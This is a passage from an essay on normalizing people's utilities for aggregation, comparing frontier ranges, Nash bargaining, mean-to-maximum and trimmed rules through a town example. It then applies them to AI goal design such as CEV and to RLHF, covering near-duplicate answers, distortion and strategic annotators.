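| Library | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Stadium | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Car park | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Torture state | −990 | −990 | −10 |
| Ana's bliss | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben's bliss | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Cy's bliss | 0 | 0 | 20 |

With only the buildings in the normalizing set, range normalization picks the library by 2 to 1.8. The stadium wins if the set also includes the torture state, or bliss states that the town can't bring about. A repair works if the library stays ahead in both cases. (The results for the town are original calculations, not findings from the literature.)

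### Ranges over the Pareto frontier

Gonczarowski and Segev also give each person one point for the distance from worst to best, but they measure it only over the Pareto frontier, the options and lotteries that nothing dominates. If Mᵢ and mᵢ are person i's highest and lowest utilities on the frontier and n is the number of people, an option's score is

V(x) = (1/n) Σ (uᵢ(x) − mᵢ) / (Mᵢ − mᵢ).

The "social inefficiency" of an option is the gap between its score and the highest score available. Gonczarowski and Segev derive this measure from six axioms:

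- Pareto monotonicity: if everyone finds x at least as good as y, x is no more inefficient than y, and it is less inefficient if someone strictly prefers it.
- Anonymity: relabelling the people changes nothing.
- Expected inefficiency: a lottery is as inefficient as its outcomes are on average.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options doesn't change the differences in inefficiency between the others, provided that each person's best option and worst undominated option remain as good as before.
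- Population-size stability: if identical copies of a society exist side by side and all make the same choice, the differences in inefficiency between choices are the same as for one copy.
- Feasibility: some option has an inefficiency of zero.

They prove that only this measure satisfies all six axioms, apart from the choice of one overall unit, and that no five of them are enough.

If the fourth axiom refers to each person's worst option rather than her worst *undominated* option, the same kind of proof yields the relative utilitarian ranking instead of this rule's.

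The restriction to undominated options is also why dominated options have no effect. Whatever dominates an option is at least as good for everyone, so removing the dominated option can't lower anyone's best utility or change anyone's worst undominated option. The fourth axiom then keeps the differences between the remaining options fixed. Gonczarowski and Segev call this property invariance to dominated alternatives, and it meets Arrow's objection to the zero-one rule. They also give a reason to treat the frontier as special. If we don't know how to convert Ana's utilities into Ben's, the frontier contains the options that would have the highest total under some conversion rate, and any other option would have a lower total than one of these whatever the true rate was.

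In the test case, the torture state is not on the frontier because it is worse than every building for all three people. The car park is not on it either, because the stadium dominates it. That leaves the library, the stadium and lotteries between them. Ana's and Ben's utilities on this frontier run from 4 to 10 and Cy's from 0 to 10, so the library beats the stadium by 2 points to 1, however terrible the torture state is. The rule also fixes the original depot case, where the library keeps its lead of 1.6 to 1.5 over the car park.

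The same idea had come up in work on moral uncertainty. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) imagine a grant-maker called Abdullah, who is undecided between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
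| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

If Abdullah gives the two theories equal credence, range normalization over the first three applications picks the disease programme. Adding the rat experiment, which has no chance of winning, makes the cash transfers win by about 1.86 to 1.83. Variance normalization with equal shares also switches from the disease programme to the cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think he should choose as if the rat application had never arrived, and suggest equalizing the theories' variance over the frontier only.

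### What the frontier leaves out and what it lets in

Ignoring dominated options also discards information. Suppose the stadium's utility for Ana and Ben is 9.9 instead of 4, almost as high as the library's 10. Ordinary range normalization over the three buildings now picks the stadium by 2.98 to 2, because Ana and Ben would each lose only a hundredth of their range. Frontier normalization still ignores the car park because it is dominated, so the difference between 9.9 and 10 counts as a full point for each of them, and the library wins by 2 to 1.

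In the kindergarten case, the options in which a healthy child dies stay on the frontier only because each survivor gets an extra toy. If the survivors were no better off than under the cure, the cure would dominate those options. The frontier would then contain only the two original options, and the toys would beat the cure by four to one.

Some terrible options are not dominated. If Cy valued the torture state at 10.01, just above the stadium, nothing would dominate it. Ana's range would jump from 6 to 1,000, and the stadium would win. This kind of problem can arise even if nobody likes torture. Suppose the only stadium on offer carries a 16% risk of the torture state. This risky stadium is worth about −155 to Ana and Ben, but at 6.8 it is still Cy's favourite, so it is on the frontier. The car park then beats the library by 2.61 to 2, with the risky stadium last at 1. If the town drops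 the stadium from the list, the library beats the car park by 2 to 1.

The private bliss states are on the frontier too. A lottery with a 20% chance of Ana's bliss, 20% of Ben's and 60% of Cy's is better for everyone than any building, so all the buildings drop off the frontier and only the bliss states determine people's units. Cy's weight is again 50 times Ana's, and if the bliss states are unavailable, the stadium wins. Frontier normalization does keep the bliss states tied when the torture state is added, whereas in the earlier bliss example adding it broke the tie in Cy's favour.

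If a single bliss state were best for everyone, it would be the only point on the frontier. Everyone's range would then be zero, and the formula couldn't compare the library with the stadium. Gonczarowski and Segev exclude such cases by assuming that nobody is indifferent along the entire frontier.

This makes it hard to choose a normalizing set. When people disagree about which of two options is better, both are on the frontier, so the rule becomes a majority vote and can produce the same cycles as before. Normalizing over every option that could arise prevents the cycles, but the frontier of that set may contain only blissful options. The rule works best when the set is limited and nobody's favourite option is catastrophic for someone else.

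Gonczarowski and Segev apply it to one such setting, the allocation of objects without money. They study random serial dictatorship, in which people take turns in random order to pick an object. By their worst-case measure, no other method that asks only for rankings and gives people no reason to lie can reduce inefficiency by more than 28%. They also show that the ranges are practical to compute. The formula needs only the worst object each person could receive in some efficient allocation, and a fast algorithm finds it, even though it can be intractable to decide whether a particular person could receive a particular object in some efficient allocation.

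### Gains over a common catastrophe

The product rule from the torture example measures everyone's gains from a fixed point. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, assume an "origin" that is one of the worst states for everyone, such as the death of the whole society. They rank options by the product

Π (uᵢ(x) − oᵢ),

where oᵢ is person i's utility for the origin. People's best options play no part in the formula, so bliss that is out of reach can't affect how the library compares with the stadium.

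The bad end of the scale still matters, which is why the stadium won when the torture state was the origin. Ranking by products is the same as ranking by the sum of the logarithms,

Σ ln(uᵢ(x) − oᵢ).

When the options differ little compared with their distance from the origin, one extra unit for person i adds about 1/(uᵢ(x) − oᵢ) to this sum. Someone whose options are a hundred times further above the catastrophe therefore has about a hundredth of the influence, much as under range normalization. The product rule allows slightly less variation in how people value the catastrophe. If Cy values it at −10, the library wins only if Ana and Ben value it above about −10.5, whereas under range normalization the library stays ahead down to −14.

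If all three valued the catastrophe at −990, the library would win by 990 million to about 988 million. The death of the whole society may come closer than torture to being equally bad for everyone, but altruists will mind other people's deaths more than egoists do, and so will lose influence to the egoists.

The product rule handles available bliss better than a sum does. With the torture state as the origin, it gives Ana's and Ben's bliss a 17% chance each and Cy's 66%. Range normalization over the bliss states and the buildings ranks that lottery equal to giving one person bliss for certain. The product rule also ranks Ana's bliss and Ben's equally, but ranks a coin toss between them above either one. Many people would call that fair, but it violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, which require a coin toss between two equally good options to be exactly as good as each of them.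 The rule therefore doesn't satisfy one of the premises of Harsanyi's theorem.

### Bargaining from a realistic starting point

John Nash's bargaining solution maximizes the same product, but it measures gains from the disagreement point, the outcome if the parties can't agree. If the fallback is again an empty plot, worth 0 to everyone, neither the torture state nor unreachable bliss has any effect.

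The library alone gives Cy no gain, so the product of everyone's gains is zero. The best bargain is a lottery with a 44% chance of the library and a 56% chance of the stadium, which gives Ana and Ben an expected 6.67 each and Cy 5.56. If the bliss states are available, each state gets a one-third chance, even though Ana and Ben each assign their own bliss state 50 times the utility that Cy assigns to Cy's.

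Bargaining power now depends on the disagreement point instead of the extremes. If the plot already has a car park that would stay without a deal, disagreement is worth 5 to Cy and still 0 to the others. The library's chance then falls from 44% to 11% because Cy is already fairly content.

When no negotiation takes place, someone also has to choose the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates for bargaining between moral theories, including doing nothing and a hypothetical point where every theory gets its worst option. In the town, if everyone's worst option is taken from the whole list, the torture state affects the result again and the stadium wins outright. If it is taken only from the frontier, the library gets a two-thirds chance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that Nash bargaining and normalization handle dominated options about equally well,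 since both can ignore them by using only the frontier.

A bad disagreement point can also let an unlikely theory decide. Suppose a person has 99% credence in a theory that prefers option a and 1% in a second theory, which prefers option b and considers disagreement as bad as a. By Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula, b wins for certain if, according to the first theory, the gap between b and disagreement is more than 99 times the gap between a and b, with disagreement the worst of the three. This resembles Sophie's case, where a small credence in absolutism kept her from lying to the murderer.

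Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that the result of Nash bargaining depends on how decisions are grouped. Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to total utilitarianism, under which the choice about the money matters much more, and common-sense morality, under which the choice about killing matters much more. If she treats the decisions separately, Nash bargaining recommends a coin toss for each. If she treats them as one, it recommends letting the two die and giving the money to reducing extinction risk. On a scale from −10 to 10, that combination has a value of 9 under both theories, while the two coin tosses have an expected value of 0 under both. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer normalization.

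### From the mean to the maximum

Other repairs keep the whole normalizing set but use a statistic that extremes affect less. Mean absolute deviation is one example. Another is mean-to-maximum scaling, the rule that Sepielli mentioned, which gives each person the weight

wᵢ = 1 / (max uᵢ − mean uᵢ).

*Best utility normalisation method to date?*, a blog post about choosing between utility functions, explains that this method is appealing because it gives everyone an equal chance to move the outcome away from a random choice and towards their own favourite.

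A person's worst option enters this formula only through the mean, so a rare torture state matters little. If it has a share p of the measure and the three buildings split the rest equally, the library and the stadium tie when

5.33 + 994.67p = 1.2 × (5 + 15p).

The stadium wins if torture states make up more than about 7 in 10,000 of the measure, roughly the same threshold as under mean absolute deviation. If they make up half, Cy's weight is about 40 times Ana's.

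Good extremes have their full effect no matter how rare they are, because a single bliss state sets the maximum. Even if each private bliss state has a share of only one in a billion, Ana's best is about 995 units above her mean, and Cy's best is about 15 units above Cy's mean. Cy's weight is then about 66 times Ana's, so the stadium wins if no bliss state is achievable.

The blog post gives other objections to the mean. Like the variance, it is sensitive to duplicates, and it isn't clear whether an option that leads to twenty further choices should count once or twenty times. The mean also includes options that nobody would consider sensible. The post therefore replaces the random choice with a random dictator, a lottery that picks a person at random and selects that person's favourite option. Each person's weight is then one divided by the difference between their utility from their favourite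 option and their expected utility from this lottery.

The torture state doesn't affect the weights, just as it didn't affect the measure based on people's favourites. The random dictator picks the library two times out of three, which leaves Ana and Ben each 2 units short of their best on average and Cy 6.67 short, so their weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.15. Moving from the stadium to the library adds a combined 6 points for Ana and Ben and subtracts 1.5 for Cy.

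The library wins too easily, partly because of the double counting that the post itself discusses. Ana and Ben outnumber Cy, so the random dictator usually gives them what they want, which raises their weights. Their majority then counts a second time when the weighted utilities are added up. If a share q of the people want one option and everyone else wants another, the two sides' influence is in the ratio q² to (1 − q)². A majority of two to one counts as four to one, and nine people who agree count 81 times as much as one dissenter.

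The private bliss states also defeat the rule, because they replace the buildings as people's favourites. A commenter on the post points out that if people can choose which option the random dictator would implement for them, they might name a bad one to reduce everyone else's weight. If Cy named the torture state, Ana would fall 333 units short of her best instead of 2, and the stadium would win.

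### Ranges that ignore the tails

Statisticians often avoid the range because outliers can distort it. Navarro and Foxcroft, in a statistics textbook, give the example of the numbers from 2 to 10 and −100. The range is 110, but without −100 it is 8. They suggest the interquartile range instead, which ignores the lowest and highest quarters of the data. *Standardization*, from an online text on data analysis, describes a general version that rescales data by the distance between any two symmetric percentiles.

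To apply this to preferences, the town could ignore a fixed share of options at each end of each person's ranking. Suppose the normalizing set has 100 entries with equal shares, mostly designs for the three buildings in roughly equal numbers, and the rule ignores each person's top five and bottom five. Up to five torture states then have no effect, however bad they are, and the library wins by 2 to 1.8. A sixth would raise Ana's range from 10 to 1,000 and Cy's from 10 to 20, and the stadium would win. That sixth state would cut Ana's weight to a hundredth of its previous value in a single step, whereas variance normalization lowers her weight gradually as the share of torture states grows.

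If there are only a few torture states, the rule also gives a sensible result when the danger is real, because everyone keeps the original weight of 0.1 and the stadium with a 16% risk of torture loses.

The ignored tails include one private bliss state for each person, so unreachable bliss can't hurt the library's chances. But if bliss is available and the weights stay at 0.1, Cy never gets a turn, and Ana and Ben become utility monsters.

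Trimming can create another kind of monster by excluding the option a person cares about most. Suppose one of the 100 entries is a clinic that Cy urgently needs and values at 1,000, while the other buildings differ by only 0.01 for Cy. The rule ignores the clinic when it sets Cy's unit, so Cy's faint preference between a stadium and a library counts for a full point. If the clinic is available, it gets 100,000 points from Cy alone.

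Extreme options are hardest to handle when there are many of them. Anyone who can describe one torture state can describe many more that differ in small details, so a list of everything conceivable might contain far more torture states than library designs. If torture states make up more than half of the list, ignoring equal shares at both ends can never remove them all, and a large cut-off can even remove the library designs instead. With 60 torture states and 40 library designs, ignoring 45 options at each end leaves ten torture states and no library designs. Counting near-duplicates as one option would help, but somebody would have to decide which torture states are near-duplicates.

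### Comparisons from outside preferences

All these rules are attempts to derive a common unit from people's preferences. A planner could instead base the unit on something else, such as how intensely people feel enjoyment and distress. Suppose good evidence showed that one of Cy's units mattered as much as one of Ana's or Ben's. The library would then beat the stadium by 20 to 18, and adding a depot, a torture state or a bliss state to the list would not change that, because evidence about the people doesn't depend on which options are listed.

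The evidence can be approximate. In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2009) builds a theory on partial comparisons of people's physical and psychological states that leave some pairs unranked. He finds that very weak assumptions can narrow the choice considerably. Suppose the town knows only that one of Cy's units is worth between 0.5 and 5 of Ana's or Ben's. It can't choose between the library and the safe stadium, because the result changes at a ratio of 1.2. But it can reject the stadium with a 16% risk of torture, which wins only above a ratio of about 48.

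Another outside standard uses income. Gonczarowski and Segev report that Fleurbaey and Zuber give axioms for a rule under which everyone has the same marginal utility of income at a poverty line. An extra dollar then counts equally for any two people at that line, however good or bad the options on the list are. But the planner must decide that a dollar there should count equally for someone with a costly disability and someone in good health.

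These methods remove the dependence on the list of options, but they require the kind of information normalization was meant to do without. They also don't limit what a person with enormous stakes can claim. If Ana's and Cy's units are equal, Ana's bliss outweighs Cy's by 1,000 to 20. Pearce argues that economists are poorly equipped to discuss the information these methods require. He blames Paul Samuelson's narrow standard for what counts as a meaningful concept, which left the profession without an accepted language for facts about utility that go beyond ordinary choices.

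The table shows how extreme options that the town doesn't choose affect its comparison of the library and the stadium under each rule.

| Repair | Dominated extremes | Undominated extremes | Numerous extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range over the Pareto frontier | No effect | A single one can set the weights | Repeating the same extreme has no further effect |
| Product of gains over a catastrophe | Only the catastrophe used as the origin matters | No effect | No effect |
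| Nash bargaining from an empty plot | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Mean to maximum | Small effect if rare | Good ones have a large effect even if rare | Bad ones have a large effect |
| Random dictator to maximum | No effect | Large effect if they are someone's favourite | No effect unless they are someone's favourite |
| Range without the tails | No effect below the cut-off | No effect below the cut-off | Fails above the cut-off |
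| Evidence from outside preferences | No effect | No effect | No effect |

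## When an AI system optimizes the total

The town can avoid most of the trouble with extreme options by keeping its list short. A council comparing a library, a stadium and a car park doesn't need to consider how Ana would feel about engineered bliss. A powerful AI system with the goal of satisfying everyone's preferences would have to consider it, because it would search through every world it could build. As its abilities grow, more of the conceivable options become available. The system could then bring about the same bliss and torture states that set people's weights.

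The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2004. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and act on the wishes they would then share. A forum post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, recommends that such an AI normalize everyone's utilities and add them up, because any other kind of goal can lead it to a choice that is bad for everyone. The post leaves people to agree on a normalization, but Harsanyi's theorem doesn't help them agree because it allows any positive weights.

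### Options that grow with the system's power

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* applies the normalization rules to the policies the agent itself could follow, which is one way to define such a system's options. A policy's value to each person is the utility that person can expect from it.

This makes people's weights depend on the AI's abilities. Suppose an AI can only put up buildings, and Ana and Ben want the library while Cy wants the stadium. Everyone's range is 10, and the library wins. An upgrade then lets the AI create the torture state and the private bliss states as well. Ana's and Ben's ranges grow to 1,990 and Cy's grows to 30, so one of Cy's units now counts for 66 times as much as one of theirs. Nobody's preferences have changed and nobody has proposed anything. (Calculations in this section without a named source are original.)

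The designers could instead base each person's range on the outcomes that person could bring about alone. Weights would then depend on people's power. A developer who could build or demolish a whole district would have a wider range than a tenant with the same tastes, and so a smaller weight.

Rules that use a mean or a variance also need a share for each policy. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* points out how arbitrary these shares can be. If an AI acts by typing the name of an option, a policy of typing at random will produce a short name more often than a long one. It is hard to see why the length of an option's name should affect Ana's weight.

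A wide search has one welcome effect when the AI can divide what people want. Suppose it has 1,000 units of some resource. Ana's utility rises by one with every unit she gets. Cy's does too, but only up to 20 units. Under range normalization, the best plan gives Cy 20 units and Ana 980, for a total of 1 + 0.98 = 1.98. Cy is fully satisfied, and Ana gives up only 2% of her range. So when there is plenty to share, giving modest wants a large weight can take little from other people.

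The result is less stable for Ana and Ben if they both always want more. Giving everything to one of them scores 1. If doubling a person's resources multiplies their utility by 1.9, an equal split scores 2/1.9, or about 1.05, which is better. If doubling multiplies it by 2.1, the equal split scores about 0.95, which is worse. A council choosing among three budgets might never consider giving one person everything, but in the second case an optimizer would find that plan and carry it out for a gain of about 0.05.

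In practice a system would only approximate the maximum, but Aziz shows in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* that this still provides a guarantee. Suppose an outcome reaches a fraction α of the highest possible normalized total. Then no achievable outcome is so much better that it would still leave someone better off and no one worse off after all its utilities were multiplied by α. This holds whatever units people's utilities are in.

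But the guarantee is weak when the zero point of the scale is a terrible option. In the version where the torture state is equally bad for all three people, the safe library has a total of 2.99, and a library with a 1% chance of the torture state has a total of 0.99 × 2.99. A system that accepts 99% of the maximum could therefore run a 1% risk of having everyone tortured.

### When the system learns what is possible

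An AI would also have to choose when to compute the weights. A commenter on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* considers an agent that doesn't yet know how large the universe is. If the agent fixes the weights before finding out, it will put almost all its effort into total utilitarianism when the universe turns out to be larger than expected, and almost none when it turns out to be smaller.

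For example, suppose there is an even chance that the universe has room for 10 happy lives or for 10,000. Ana values each life at 1, while Cy cares about something else and has a range of 10 in either case. Ana's expected range is 5,005, so her whole range counts for about 0.002 points in the small universe and about 2 in the large one, while Cy's counts for 1 in both.

The reply under the post suggests normalizing separately for each size, which would give Ana one point in both universes. Total utilitarianism would then get less weight in large universes and more in small ones, as the reply notes. A life would be worth a tenth of a point to Ana in the small universe and a ten-thousandth in the large one, so before learning the size, the AI would rather save one life if the universe is small than 999 if it is large. Ana would prefer to save the 999, so the AI violates the Pareto condition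 if the choice affects nobody else.

### Reasons to misreport

The weights also depend on the utilities people report. Aziz points out that if a planner adds up these utilities without normalizing them, anyone who reports the highest number for every item gets every item. Normalization prevents this crudest form of manipulation, since multiplying all one's numbers by a thousand then has no effect.

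A person can still change the result by misreporting some of her utilities. When the torture state is worth −990 to Ana and Ben and −10 to Cy, the stadium beats the library under range normalization by 2.988 to 2.5. If Ana claims that she minds the torture state no more than a car park, her reported range shrinks to 10 and her score for the stadium falls from 0.994 to 0.4. The library then wins by 2.5 to 2.394. She could get a similar effect by exaggerating how much she cares about buildings.

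Even without extreme options, range normalization gives people a reason to exaggerate. If raising an option's score a little makes a better result more likely, raising it to the maximum usually helps more. A voter with little influence therefore does best by scoring every option either 0 or 1, which turns range voting into approval voting. It would be dangerous for an AI to rely on such ballots, although approval voting is a reasonable way to hold an election.

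Suppose Ben copies Ana's claim. On their reports, the library scores 2.5 and the stadium 1.8. If the AI can only build the library by running some risk of the torture state, it will accept a risk of up to 28%, since 0.72 × 2.5 = 1.8. A council would not believe that Ana and Ben are indifferent between torture and a car park, but an AI that took its goal from their reports would act as if they were. By hiding their preference for a car park over torture, they gained influence over the library decision but lost the protection that preference would have given them.

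An AI that could read people's preferences directly would make lying useless, but it would still give more weight to people who trained themselves to care less about torture.

People could also gain by adding options. In the town, Cy could cut Ana's weight by proposing a depot. With a capable AI, he could do this just by showing the system how to build something Ana dreads, without asking it to build it. Showing it how to create Ana's private bliss state would also work, if the AI could create it but had good reason not to. Fixing the normalizing set in advance would prevent this kind of manipulation.

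### Does variance normalization reward honesty?

Some writers on AI alignment favour variance normalization because they think it is strategy-proof (nobody can ever gain by misreporting) when people share the same beliefs about how likely the options are. The idea has some basis in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, which uses an argument about voting power to compare people's influence.

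Let u be Ana's true utilities and r her report, and suppose she has only a tiny influence. As in that argument, her chance of reversing a near tie between options a and b is proportional to the difference between them, now measured in r, while her gain is the difference in u. If every pair of options is equally likely to be nearly tied for first place, her expected benefit is proportional to

Σ (r(a) − r(b)) (u(a) − u(b)),

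added up over all pairs. Among reports with the same variance, the sum is largest when r is a rescaled copy of u, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So honesty is her best policy under these conditions.

If some near ties are likelier than others, each term needs a factor c(a, b) for the chance of that tie. Honesty remains best if the rule gives everyone the same value of

Σ c(a, b) (r(a) − r(b))²,

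which is variance normalization when each factor is proportional to the product of the two options' shares. A single rule can match only one set of chances, which is why people need to share their beliefs. But shared beliefs are not enough, because the rule's measure over options has to match them.

People can gain a lot of influence by lying about an option that has a large share of the measure but no real chance of winning. Suppose the torture state has a quarter of the measure, the same as each building, although everyone knows it will never come close to winning. If Ana reports her utility for it honestly, her standard deviation is about 431. If she claims to find it exactly as good as the average building, her standard deviation is about 3.6, and her influence over the buildings is 121 times as large. To remove this incentive to lie, the rule would have to give the torture state no measure,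 and then it would no longer affect anyone's weight. Available bliss states would keep their measure because they might win.

Sharing beliefs doesn't help in a small group either, because one person's report can change the result a lot. In the original version of the town example, variance normalization with equal shares puts the library first, about 0.24 ahead of the car park. If Ben, who likes the library least, knows the others' preferences and pretends to like the car park as much as the stadium, the car park wins by about 0.66. The same lie worked under range normalization.

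No normalization can remove such opportunities entirely. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any deterministic voting rule with at least three possible winners either has a dictator or sometimes rewards lying. Choosing a random dictator avoids the problem, because people can only lose by misstating their favourite. But the normalization based on a random dictator can still reward lying, as a reply under *Best utility normalisation method to date?* acknowledges.

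### Evidence from training language models

Developers already combine many people's judgements when they train language models, though no experiment has had an AI choose among engineered worlds. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer, and training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. Research on this process shows that results can depend on which options people compare, but it covers finite sets of answers, not worlds, and doesn't report the bliss or torture effects in any system.

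The usual method uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of choosing one answer over another depends on the difference between their scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when people disagree, this method ranks answers by their Borda score, given unlimited data and a separate score for every answer. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to one drawn at random from those used for comparison. Arrow used a rule of this kind, rank-order voting, in his example of the dead candidate.

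A losing answer can therefore win if the set includes a worse copy of it. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer x to y, and the rest prefer y to x. If we count an answer's comparison with itself as half a win, x scores 0.55 and y scores 0.45. Now add y′, a slightly clumsier version of y that everyone ranks just below y. x's score rises to 0.57, but y now wins with 0.63 because it always beats y′.

Extreme answers have less effect here than under range normalization, because annotators report which answer they prefer but not by how much. If everyone ranks a horrifying answer last, adding it gives every other answer the same number of extra wins and doesn't change their order, however horrifying it is.

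#### Near-duplicate answers

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard method isn't robust to near-duplicate answers. Their example uses one prompt, "Describe Paris". The model gpt-4o-mini wrote the answers and also stood in for three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard method gave the highest average reward to descriptions that emphasized romance when it used the original set of answers, but to those that emphasized art after the researchers added near-duplicates.

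Their remedy gives each answer a weight equal to the share of the space of answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the set. Near-duplicates therefore divide a region between them. For instance, if the space is a square with answers at three of its corners, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth answer close to one of them leaves the other two with 0.34 and 0.24. In the Paris test, the rewards from the weighted method barely changed when near-duplicates were added. Procaccia and colleagues caution that one test with simulated annotators doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

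This resembles the remedy MacAskill and colleagues proposed for duplicates under variance normalization, and it has the same weakness. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on how one represents answers as points and measures the distance between them.

Weighting by region protects against a crowd of near-identical answers, but it also gives unusual answers more influence. If four answers lie at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 on a line from 0 to 1, the isolated answer at 1 gets a weight of 0.4, compared with 0.25 under equal weights.

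#### How much average utility comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far training on comparisons can fall short of the highest average utility. They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that users choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, where a parameter β sets how reliably they pick the answer they prefer. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers.

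If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

At β = 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first about 99.3% of the time, and the bound is about 2.53. The loss arises because choices reflect the strength of a preference only up to a point. Suppose 2.5% of users value answer a at 1 and answer b at 0, while the others value b at 0.01 and a at 0. Each answer wins about half the comparisons, even though a's average utility is about 2.5 times b's.

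Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a way of responding that wins at least half the time against any alternative, rather than scoring answers. RLHF does worse. If training can move the model freely, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the bound, or about 6.4 at β = 5. But developers usually keep the model close to the one they started with, and then the worst case grows exponentially with β. If the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, Gölz and colleagues find no limit on the distortion in terms of β.

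Their proof of the exponential result uses three answers and depends on how often each appears in comparisons. The version below uses original numbers, with β = 5.

| Answer | Utility for 97% of users | Utility for 3% of users | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |

Answer a beats b about 71% of the time. Both usually lose to c, but b beats c slightly more often than a does (3.6% of the time against 3.2%) because a few users feel strongly about b. If c appears more than about 109 times as often as either a or b, b's extra wins against c outweigh its losses to a, and b scores higher than a. This does no harm if the model can learn to give answer c. But if the original model almost never gives c and has to stay close to its old behaviour, training favours b over a, and the average utility falls from about 0.19 to 0.03.

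Here an excellent option that is nearly out of reach determines the choice between two others, as the unreachable bliss states did in the town. It does this by appearing often, without lengthening anyone's range.

Gölz and colleagues also don't solve the problem of finding a common unit. They assume a scale on which one user's gain can offset another's loss when they limit every user's utilities to between 0 and 1 and average them.

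Replacing RLHF with Nash learning doesn't remove all dependence on the set of options either. According to Halpern and colleagues, exact copies of an answer don't affect the result, but approximate copies can, however close they are. They also describe a more basic failure in reward models that score many answers with one set of parameters. Such a model can give the lower score to an answer that every annotator prefers, because fitting the other comparisons reduces the overall error more. A system trained this way could violate the Pareto condition, which is a separate problem from how to weigh people against each other.

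#### Strategic annotators

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines training as strategy-proof if no annotator can expect to gain by labelling answers according to preferences other than her own, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that RLHF doesn't meet this standard when annotators choose with some randomness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that people who understand how the system combines labels could also influence it by choosing which comparisons to provide. They would then be changing the set of options as well as their own votes.

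*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that RLHF approaches a strategy-proof rule as annotators' choices become less random. If choices are random, an annotator can exaggerate a mild preference by picking the same side more consistently. Without that randomness, she can still misstate which side she prefers, but she can't exaggerate how strongly she prefers it. Sincere annotators can't express strength either, so in the kindergarten case, four votes for an extra toy would outweigh one vote for a cure.
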